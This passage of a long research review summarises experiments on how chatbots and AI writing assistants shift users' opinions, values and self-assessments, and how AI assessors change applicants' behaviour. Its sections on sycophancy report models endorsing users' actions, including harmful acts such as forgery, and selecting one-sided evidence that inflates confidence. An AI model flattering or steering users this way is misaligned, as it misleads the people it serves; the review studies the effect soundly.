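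The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about one of four topics, such as the death penalty or fracking. People who used a slanted assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its side, while the control group's opinions did not change. The researchers warned some users about the slant before they began and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, as saying that "nothing helped". According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a disclaimer like the ones chatbots display also failed to reduce the effect.

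If people had shifted their opinions only because they mistook the assistant for a neutral source, these warnings should have helped, but they didn't. Dolan reports that the researchers now wonder whether a warning would work if it appeared alongside each suggestion. The experiments measured opinions only in the short term, so they don't show whether a writing assistant's influence lasts as long as that of the persuasive chatbots.

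### Chatbots told not to persuade

The researchers in all of these experiments gave the system a side to take. It is harder to test whether a chatbot changes people's judgements when nobody has told it to, because the study then needs a comparison group that doesn't talk to a chatbot.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lacked such a group. Its 336 participants stated how much the United States should spend on defence, on an eight-point scale, before and after talking to one of three chatbots. On average, support for spending fell by 0.44 points among those whose chatbot argued for cuts, rose by 0.18 among those whose chatbot argued for increases, and fell by 0.25 among those whose chatbot had instructions to stay neutral.

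Rahman and colleagues cite this as evidence that a neutral chatbot can move preferences. The support is weak, because the neutral group's change was not statistically significant after Wise and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. Support is also weak for their claim that some people reacted against a chatbot whose values clashed with their own. Of 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 ended up favouring an increase, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one.

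Rahman and colleagues ran a much better test, and measured values instead of opinions. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to four groups of 50. Everyone went through the same three phases, which took about half an hour in total. In each phase, they read a real dilemma someone had posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice to that person, and filled in a third of Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire. One dilemma was the job offer in another city. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who paid half the rent and cared for a disabled sibling had signed a lease two hours away.

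No group used AI in the first or third phase. In the second, three of the groups discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as a thinking partner, promote no values and never recommend a decision. Every conversation opened with the same request for the main considerations and continued for at least five messages or until ten minutes had passed. The control group instead read a fixed text of about 350 words in the same chat window, which the researchers had compiled from answers by the same three models.

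The main outcome was a score for personal focus:

(4O + 3E) / 7 − (5C + 5T) / 10,

where O, E, C and T are a person's average marks for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, and the numbers in front are how many statements the short questionnaire had for each. A score of zero means that someone gives personal and social values equal weight. The researchers compared each chatbot group's change since the first phase with the control group's change over the same period.

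All four groups began on the social side of zero. After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points more than in the control group for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the change came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. For comparison, someone who marked each of the three statements about achievement and power one point higher and changed nothing else would raise her personal focus by 3/7, or 0.43 points, the same as the ChatGPT effect.

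By the end of the third phase, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant. Only about two thirds of this narrowing came from the chatbot groups, whose scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points between the second and third phases. The rest came from the control group, whose score rose by 0.11.

### What the control group can and can't rule out

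Rahman and colleagues centred each person's scores by subtracting her average mark, as is usual with this questionnaire, so her score for one value can change when only her marks for other values do. Suppose a woman marks the three statements about achievement and power 3 and the other 16 statements 4. Her average is 3.84, so her centred score for self-transcendence is 4 − 3.84 = 0.16. If she later marks everything 4, her average rises to 4 and that score drops to zero, although she cares about other people as much as before.

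In the experiment, centred scores for self-transcendence fell after the conversations, partly because people's average mark across all the statements rose by 0.07 to 0.26 points. The raw marks for self-transcendence fell by only 0.01 to 0.20. The conversations seem to have made success and power matter more to people without making them care much less about others. The result for personal focus doesn't depend on centring, because the formula subtracts one set of values from another and the person's average cancels out.

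The researchers acknowledge that their design can't show whether the shift came from the exchange with the chatbot or from the time it took. People in the chatbot groups spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second phase and the control group spent 9, a gap of just under four minutes. The chatbot groups also had to type messages about the dilemma, while the control group only had to scroll and read. Four more minutes of thinking about someone's career might bring ambition to mind even without a chatbot.

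The content also differed, because the fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, whereas a chatbot in a live conversation could raise new ones. If it mentioned future earnings or the value of a senior title, those points, rather than the back-and-forth, might have caused the shift. Williams-Ceci's comparison controlled for content better, because her list contained the assistant's own arguments. A control group that read another participant's whole conversation, and spent as long on it, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

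Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift comes from the models. Earlier studies found that the values commercial models express resemble those of people in Western, rich and democratic countries, who tend to put more weight on autonomy and achievement. That would explain why three companies' chatbots all moved people the same way. But the researchers didn't test whether people whose chatbot talked more about achievement shifted further. The dilemmas could also explain the shift. In each one, the person asking for help has a plan for their own life that could leave someone close to them worse off, and a helper who asks the person seeking help what matters to them may end up talking about the plan. Testing the chatbots on dilemmas with no career or move at stake would help distinguish these explanations.

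Participants rated all three chatbots favourably, but how much they liked or trusted theirs did not significantly predict how far their values shifted. People's impressions of the writing assistants were likewise no guide to the assistants' influence.

### Moving together without growing alike

Rahman and colleagues found little sign that people's values became more similar when three chatbots pushed everyone towards achievement and power. People can all shift in the same direction and remain as different from each other as before. For example, someone who cared most about tradition and someone who cared most about adventure could both put more weight on success and still disagree about what comes first.

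The advice people wrote is consistent with this. It shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma, so the conversations did affect what they wrote. But the advice was no more uniform in the chatbot groups than in the control group. Each chatbot gave different people fairly similar answers, but people wrote very different things to it and seem to have taken different points from the conversations.

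The one exception was that, by the third phase, the spread of people's value profiles had narrowed by 8% to 22% in the chatbot groups and widened by 12% in the control group. People in the chatbot groups became more alike in how sharply they ranked some values above others, but the researchers found no convergence on which values they ranked higher. The narrowing appeared only after the shift towards personal focus had faded, and no obvious mechanism explains this delay. Groups of 50 are also small for measuring spread, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies much on it.

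### A brief rise in achievement and power

This is the most direct experimental evidence that talking to an ordinary chatbot can affect how much people want status, but it is narrow. People gave achievement and power more weight for a few minutes. The score is based on three one-line statements per phase and leaves out Schwartz's separate value for prestige and public image. Nobody in the study gained or lost status, or had a chance to compete for it. The researchers also didn't score which course of action people recommended, so it is unknown whether those who had talked to a chatbot were more likely to tell the stranger to take the job.

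A brief shift could still matter if it comes while someone is making a decision, and Rahman and colleagues point out that people often consult a chatbot at that point. In the game with the two watches, neither colleague buys at a price of 6 points. If a conversation made the 10 points of admiration feel worth 13 to each of them that afternoon, more than twice the price, both would buy, and they would still have the watches after the feeling passed. The woman could likewise accept the job during a brief shift.

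That is only an illustration, because no experiment has measured how much a rise in self-enhancement scores changes what people will pay for status. Participants were also advising strangers and had nothing at stake themselves. People might be easier to sway about their own lives, because they would talk longer and reveal more, or harder, because they know their circumstances and have to live with the result.

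### Why some shifts lasted and others faded

Effects lasted at least two weeks in the experiments with persuasive chatbots but disappeared within one task in the experiment with neutral ones, though these results conflict less than they seem to.

| Experiment | What people judged | Cases at the later test | Time of the later test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | How immoral an act was | The same acts | 14 to 16 days later | Shift still present, but perhaps partly drift |
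| Lyu and colleagues | What to do in moral dilemmas | The same dilemmas | Two weeks later | Shift still present, but smaller |
| Rahman and colleagues | Which values matter more | A new dilemma and new statements | The next task in the same session | No detectable difference from the control |

The most important difference is probably what people had to do in the later test. In the first two experiments, they returned to cases they had already discussed. Someone who has decided that a manager's nepotism is fairly forgivable can remember that verdict, or the argument that persuaded her, for a long time. In the third experiment, an effect could persist only if it extended to a dilemma the chatbot had never mentioned and to statements the person had never seen. This is a much stricter test, and it comes closer to showing whether someone's values have changed.

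The instructions mattered as well. A persuasive chatbot leaves people with reasons for a conclusion, whereas a thinking partner with no conclusion to offer may only bring certain values to mind for a while. Psychologists have long known that the influence of such reminders fades, and Rahman and colleagues favour this explanation of their result. Deliberate attempts to shift values can have longer effects. They cite a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others, which still had a detectable effect on values four weeks later.

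Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than ordinary social influence, because other researchers have found that people who adjust their opinions to match those of others return to their earlier views within about three days. But conforming to other people's opinions is very different from hearing five minutes of arguments tailored to one's own answers. Only an experiment in which people and chatbots make the same arguments could show whose influence lasts longer.

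None of these experiments tested repeated use, and a shift too small to detect after one conversation might still build up over many. Rahman and colleagues measured the third-phase differences with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point either way. If each conversation left 0.01 points of extra personal focus, their experiment could not have detected it, yet someone who asked a chatbot for advice twice a week would move by a full point in about a year. It is equally possible that no effect remains by the next morning. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months and measure their values on days when they had not talked to a chatbot.

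## Experiments on flattering chatbots and how people rank themselves

Rahman and colleagues told their chatbots to promote no values. Everyday assistants also praise people and take their side, which could change how people think they compare with others. In the decision formula, this would change belief (p), although someone who rates herself more highly may pursue things she would otherwise have left to others.

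### Feeling better than average

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to affirm each person's view in one group and to question it in another. A third group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, and a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

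Flattering chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse. People who had talked to a flattering chatbot also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This was a change in how people saw themselves, since a short chat about gun control can't raise intelligence. A good mood may explain part of the change, because people tend to judge themselves more kindly when they feel pleased.

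The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three companies' models, tested separately two things that flattering chatbots do. Some chatbots gave facts on the person's side of the issue, and others validated the person without giving facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment of the conversation.

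People can rank themselves higher without gaining status. If everyone in an office comes to believe they are in the top third, their order stays the same, and more of them are wrong about their own rank.

An inflated self-ranking could make people compete either more or less. Someone who mainly wants to feel admired might be satisfied with the praise and not compete further. But praise could also lead people to enter contests they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a promotion is worth 10 points to the woman with the job offer, and applying takes 3 points of effort. If she thinks her chance is 25%, she expects to gain 2.5 points and doesn't apply. If a chatbot's praise raises her estimate to 40%, she expects to gain 4 points and applies, although she wants the promotion no more than before. If ten colleagues do the same, they put in a total of 30 points of effort for a promotion worth 10. This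 is only an illustration, because neither Rathje and colleagues nor the other researchers below measured whether people compete harder after a chatbot praises them.

### Being told that you are in the right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how common flattery is before testing its effects. The researchers gave 11 language models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done, and counted how often the answers endorsed the person's actions. They report that the models endorsed those actions 49% more often than humans did.

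According to Stanford University (2026), that figure averages two sets of prompts. It appears to be a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 general questions, human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so about 87% of the time, 48 points more. The other set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had condemned the poster, so the human rate was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In a third set, which described harmful acts such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

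These rates leave out answers that didn't clearly take a side. On the general questions, half the models gave no more than about 885 clear answers out of 3,027, so the 87% rate covers only a minority of their answers. The models are also out of date, since they were tested from March to August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (2025).

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either defended or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, everyone rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the average difference, on scales from 1 to 7, between people who received affirmation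 and people who received criticism.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In people's own conflicts, affirmation raised their ratings of how right they were by 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 10%. These effects were smaller than for imagined conflicts, perhaps because people knew much more about their own conflicts than the chatbot did. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, which was the closest thing to a measure of behaviour. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. The affirming replies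 were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

The experiments had no neutral group. In the live chats, one chatbot was instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. Some or even most of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral group was hard to create because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. They also checked that their flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did. The comparison is therefore a fair test of replacing people's usual assistant with a critical one, but it can't show whether they would be better off with no assistant.

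In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and informal and half were machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although AI had written all of them. Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the supposed human more, rating its moral character about a point higher, but trusting the AI less did not protect them from its influence. Warnings did not protect users of the slanted writing assistants either. Whether people thought the adviser was objective seemed to matter more, since affirmation had a larger effect on those who did.

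These experiments measured how people judged a single quarrel and what they intended to do about it, not how they ranked themselves or what others thought of them. Someone who refuses to apologise could lose the good opinion of friends, and so lose real status while gaining self-regard. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that flattering AI can also put people off human company over time, which would give them fewer chances to find out what others think of them.

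### How selected evidence misleads a careful person

In Rathje's third experiment, people became surer because of one-sided facts. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain mathematically how this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly well. Their account starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a person should assign to a hypothesis h after seeing some data d:

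p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′),

where p(h) is how probable she thought h was beforehand, p(d | h) is how likely the data would be if h were true, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses she is considering.

Suppose a chatbot user is trying to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. She thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. Suppose also that ten sequences fit the narrow rule and a hundred fit the broad one, including those ten. She tells the chatbot that she favours the narrow rule, and it shows her 8-10-12. That sequence had a 1 in 10 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one, so her confidence in the narrow rule should rise from 50% to 91%. A second such example should raise it to 99%.

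Her reasoning is correct if the chatbot draws its examples at random from those that fit the true rule. But a sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit whatever she has just said. It would have shown her 8-10-12 under either rule, so the example doesn't help her work out which is true. If the broad rule is true, an unbiased chatbot would, nine times out of ten, show her a sequence that breaks the narrow rule, and she would drop her guess at once.

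Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, people who talk to such a chatbot learn nothing. Suppose half of a large group favour each rule, and the chatbot gives each person an example that fits their guess. Those who favour the narrow rule all become 91% confident in it. Of those who favour the broad rule, nine in ten see an example that rules out the narrow rule, and the rest see one that fits both and become 91% confident in the narrow rule. The group's average confidence in the narrow rule is still 50%, but almost everyone is now much more confident in one rule or the other.

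United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another model in which an AI confirms a perfectly rational user's hunch. She takes each confirmation as grounds for a bolder version of the hunch, which the AI then confirms too.

To test their account, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to play this game with GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. Players saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and did both again after each of two more sequences. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose those sequences.

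| Chatbot | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Told to contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With the ordinary chatbot, players found the rule only a fifth as often as with random sequences, and they grew slightly more confident. They did about as badly with the chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. A fifth chatbot had instructions to make players feel clever but none about which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of its players found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the compliments.

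Discovery rates did not differ significantly between the group whose guesses were confirmed and the group whose guesses were contradicted. More people dropped out before giving their final confidence rating in the random group (16%) than in the confirming group (2%), which could distort the comparison of confidence, though probably not enough to explain the 66-point gap. The contradicting chatbot's low score suggests that an assistant that always disagrees isn't the best remedy. A sequence such as 2-8-14 disproves "rising by two" but still fits "rising even numbers", whereas random examples tend to break both rules.

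This bears on epistemic autonomy because the chatbot chose which sequences the players reasoned about, even though they did their own reasoning and every sequence was valid. Something similar could happen to the woman if she asked whether she was ready for a senior job and the chatbot mentioned only her successes. However, the number puzzle had low stakes and a correct answer, and the players weren't judging themselves.

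### Whether ordinary assistants make people more extreme

Some newer experiments suggest that people discount flattery better than these results imply. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of thirty, such as choosing investments, forecasting the stock market or deciding how much money to share with a stranger. Before deciding, people said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to an ordinary chatbot, talk to one told to be more sycophantic, or decide without a chat.

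The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet after chatting with it, people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. A more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but it still did not leave people further apart than they would have been without AI.

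The main reason seems to be that the chatbot supplied useful information along with the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used it were more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people have learned to allow for sycophancy. In the number game, a woman who knew the chatbot would always choose a sequence to fit her guess would see that 8-10-12 was equally likely under both rules and stay at 50%. As this explanation predicts, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others.

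The players in Batista and Griffiths's study evidently didn't make that allowance. They may have assumed that a chatbot running a game would choose its examples fairly, whereas people who ask for advice on an investment may expect some encouragement.

The choice of comparison group also explains much of the apparent conflict. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary AI advice with none. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes, and that part of the Rathje evidence agrees with the newer result. But the thirty tasks didn't ask people to judge their own talents or conduct, and people may be more eager to believe what they hear about those. An experiment on self-ranking with the same three groups would be better evidence than any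 of these studies on whether everyday assistants inflate how people rank themselves.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also found that sycophancy had little effect on average. In the experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy first, the ordinary model, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. People's confidence in their opinions rose by 0.38 points on average on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. They changed their opinions at about the same rate with each version.

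Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary model, although this difference was no longer quite significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed modest differences in the average. It also had no group that thought about the questions without AI, so the general rise in confidence may have had nothing to do with AI.

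Confidence can also rise without flattery. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked hard questions. The researchers made sure that the AI's advice on these questions was wrong. People with access to the advice were right about a third as often as those without it, but nearly twice as confident. A fluent answer may be enough to make people feel sure, whether or not it agrees with what they already thought.

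### How much agreement people like

In all three of Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people preferred flattering chatbots to disagreeable ones. They also saw the flattering ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and said they were 13% more likely to return to the affirming chatbot.

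The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar comparison by Hall and Hart that included an ordinary chatbot. They asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed answers. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

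Someone whose chatbot keeps objecting has more to reply to, so longer answers aren't necessarily a sign of better thinking. Naveed and Fain found something similar in a second study, in which 198 people revised emails using a chatbot's feedback. On average, people added about 15 words after feedback from the objective version and 7 after feedback from the mildly sycophantic one, but their final emails were no better.

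Although people like agreement, they don't seem to want more of it than ordinary assistants already give. Naveed and Fain's participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. If users rate real chats the same way, companies that train assistants on those ratings have little reason to make the assistants more flattering, but could annoy users by making them much less flattering.

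## Studies of people judged by AI, and judged for using it

An AI assessor's scores can change a person's actual standing, unlike a chatbot's flattery. Researchers have studied how people behave when they expect an AI to judge them, and how other people rate those who rely on AI. These experiments are closer to real competition than a questionnaire about values, but they mostly measure behaviour and status and provide much less evidence about what people want.

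### Presenting oneself to a machine

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. Most of the studies compared people expecting an AI assessor with people expecting a human one. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task, but they weren't told what the task was. On scales from 1 to 7, those expecting an AI agreed more with analytical statements such as "I would figure things out logically" (6.00, against 5.59 for those expecting a human) and less with intuitive ones such as "I would go by what felt good to me" (4.20 against 4.82).

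People also described themselves as more analytical to an algorithm when they had something to gain. Goergen and colleagues offered online workers a chance to join a real pool of research participants, and 1,789 of them ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four are at the top and 26 if all four are at the bottom. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person, a small difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places. The researchers found a similar difference among 278 freelancers who applied to organise an event, although they couldn't fully randomise who saw which advertisement.

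This seems to happen because people believe AI gives more weight to analysis than to emotion or intuition. In the college experiment, people rated how much the assessor prioritized analytical qualities, giving the AI 5.79 and the human 4.19.

Goergen and colleagues tried to weaken this belief to test whether it causes the change. Before the ranking task, they asked some people to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. These people then presented themselves much like those facing a human. The median was 20 in both groups, compared with 18 for people who faced the algorithm without this exercise. In another experiment, the researchers told people it was a mistake to think algorithms can't process emotions. These people ranked the analytical attributes even lower than those who expected a human did. But that instruction came close to telling them which attributes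 to promote, so the first experiment is better evidence.

Keeping a human involved helped only partly. When applicants learned that an AI would screen them but a person would make the final decision, their answers fell between those of the other two groups.

People also adjust their answers for human assessors. In a two-stage study, Goergen and colleagues asked some participants how they approach tasks, without mentioning any assessment. These participants averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for people expecting an AI. Expecting an AI therefore raised scores more than twice as much as expecting a human.

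The researchers then calculated who would pass if an employer accepted only people scoring above 6. They report that 27% of all participants would pass with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Chance probably explains some of this, because few people answer the same questions identically twice. The figure also depends on the fixed cutoff. If the employer instead took the ten highest scorers, and every applicant added the same amount to their score, the same ten people would get in and the extra display would cancel out, as in other status races. Different people would get in only if some applicants adjusted more than others, and the effect was stronger among younger people.

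AI assessment doesn't always make applicants try harder to impress. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, a 2026 paper on AI interviewers, reviews earlier research in which people interviewed by AI spoke less, showed fewer expressions and did less to manage the impression they made. One reason may be that a speaker can't adjust to an AI interviewer that doesn't react, whereas someone filling in a form has time to think about which answers will be rated highly.

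### Working for a machine, or not applying at all

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) studied people's work instead of their self-descriptions. The researchers paid 208 people to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs. They told about half that ChatGPT would grade the captions, and the rest that a graduate student would. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Because the bonus depended on rank, people who expected a generous grader had no reason to work less hard. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption on a scale from 0 to 9.

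| | Expected ChatGPT | Expected a graduate student |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 251 | 229 |
| Average time (seconds) | 85 | 94 |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from the graduate students | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time. ChatGPT gave these captions lower grades, but the graduate students gave them slightly higher ones. Among captions of equal length, both graded those written for ChatGPT lower, by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations, depending on the grader and the instructions.

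The graduate students gave about one extra point for every 100 characters. At that rate, the 22 extra characters people wrote for ChatGPT should have earned about 0.22 points, but their scores were only 0.10 points higher. This comparison is imperfect because the expected grader affected how much people wrote. People who wrote 250 characters for a human may have been more diligent than those who wrote the same amount for ChatGPT. We can say that people wrote more for ChatGPT and that the quality was lower for the length, but not that their work was worse overall.

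Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign that people used outside tools such as ChatGPT. Pasting can't explain the lower quality, since the graduate students graded pasted captions higher. People may have pasted less for a human grader because they expected disapproval.

The researchers also asked people how happy a high score from their assigned grader made them, apart from the money. The average was 4.41 out of 5 with a human grader and 4.09 with ChatGPT. So people seem to value a high score from ChatGPT, but somewhat less than one from a person. Employers may still choose ChatGPT, because it graded everything for $11.67 plus a day of programming, while the graduate students who served as human graders cost $6,480.

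Some people choose not to compete when an AI will assess them. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) had people prepare a written job application and then decide whether to submit it or take a safe payment. Each person decided once for a human evaluator, once for ChatGPT, and once for each of two arrangements in which one advised the other. Compared with a human alone, ChatGPT alone reduced application rates by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 points among men. Rates were also lower when the human and ChatGPT worked together.

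The researchers had earlier measured how willing each person was to enter a tournament. The fall in applications came from those who had avoided it. ChatGPT gave the women in this group the best evaluations of anyone, yet they applied least often. Competitive men kept applying whether the evaluator was a human or ChatGPT, and under human evaluation those who applied had worse chances than those who did not. An AI assessor can therefore change who competes for a job even if nobody's taste for competition changes.

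AI assessment can also encourage people to apply. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a field study of technology recruitment by Avery and others, in which the share of women among the top applicants more than doubled when candidates were told that AI would assess them. Many of those women believed that an AI would be less prejudiced than a person. Beliefs about the assessor thus seem to affect both whether people compete and how they present themselves.

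### When anyone can write a good cover letter

Applicants use AI too, which can make it harder for employers to choose between them. Economists since Michael Spence in 1973 have argued that a costly action can reveal ability if it costs able people less. Suppose that looking capable is worth $20 to an applicant, and that a letter tailored to the job takes $10 worth of effort for a strong coder and $30 worth for a weak one. Only the strong coder writes one, so the employer can tell the two apart. More generally, the letter works as a signal if

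cost to a strong applicant < gain from looking capable < cost to a weak applicant.

If a language model cuts the cost to $1 for both, both send tailored letters and the employer learns nothing from them.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and attach a written proposal. They collected about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and divided them at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A language model scored proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had understood the task. Evidence of tailoring counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. Proposals almost identical to another by the same person got no credit for tailoring. The researchers measured effort by the time between opening the job advertisement and applying.

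Before ChatGPT, people who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals, and employers were willing to pay for tailoring. Raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting her price by $26. By 2024, the figure had fallen to about $15, even though a standard deviation covered more points. The value of each extra point to employers fell from roughly $9 before ChatGPT to $3 afterwards.

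Employers had good reason to lose interest in well-tailored proposals, because among the people they hired, tailoring no longer predicted that the job would go well. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer to write tended to be less tailored. The average job also attracted 63 applications, up from 29.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of writing becoming easier, because AI also changed how productive coders were and which jobs employers posted. So Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The effect also depended on what the job cost the worker, including her time.

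| Change in hiring rate | Lowest-cost fifth of workers | Highest-cost fifth of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Skilled workers who couldn't afford to bid low lost the most. Without informative letters, applicants compete more on price, and in these data the more able workers tended to have slightly higher costs. Ratings and other details visible on the website were little help in identifying these workers, because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

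Average pay in the simulation fell by 5% and workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent effort on writing. Employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires, so they may have little financial reason to look for a better signal, at least for small jobs like these.

The 19% and 14% figures come from a simulation, not from observed hiring. Real proposals still had some value in 2024, so the simulation may exaggerate what had happened by then. Galdin and Silbert also inferred each worker's ability from her bids and effort instead of testing it, assuming that able people find it easier to write a good proposal. The finding that employers would pay less for a tailored letter is firmer because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

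### The social penalty for using AI

Readers may judge a writer by whether she used AI if they can learn little else about her from the text. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments on this with more than 4,400 people. The experiments measured how others rate a person's competence and effort, which is part of her status. Dolan (2025) describes them in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

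In the first experiment, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary one at work. The AI group expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to mention the tool. The second experiment suggests that these expectations were accurate. Its 1,215 participants read descriptions of employees and rated those who had help from AI as lazier, less competent and less independent than those who had help from a colleague or no help. The result was similar whatever the employee's age, sex or occupation.

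In the third experiment, 1,718 people chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, knowing that their own pay would depend on how well the candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the non-user, and those who used it often tended to choose the daily user. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. People thought AI users were a slightly better fit for that kind of work.

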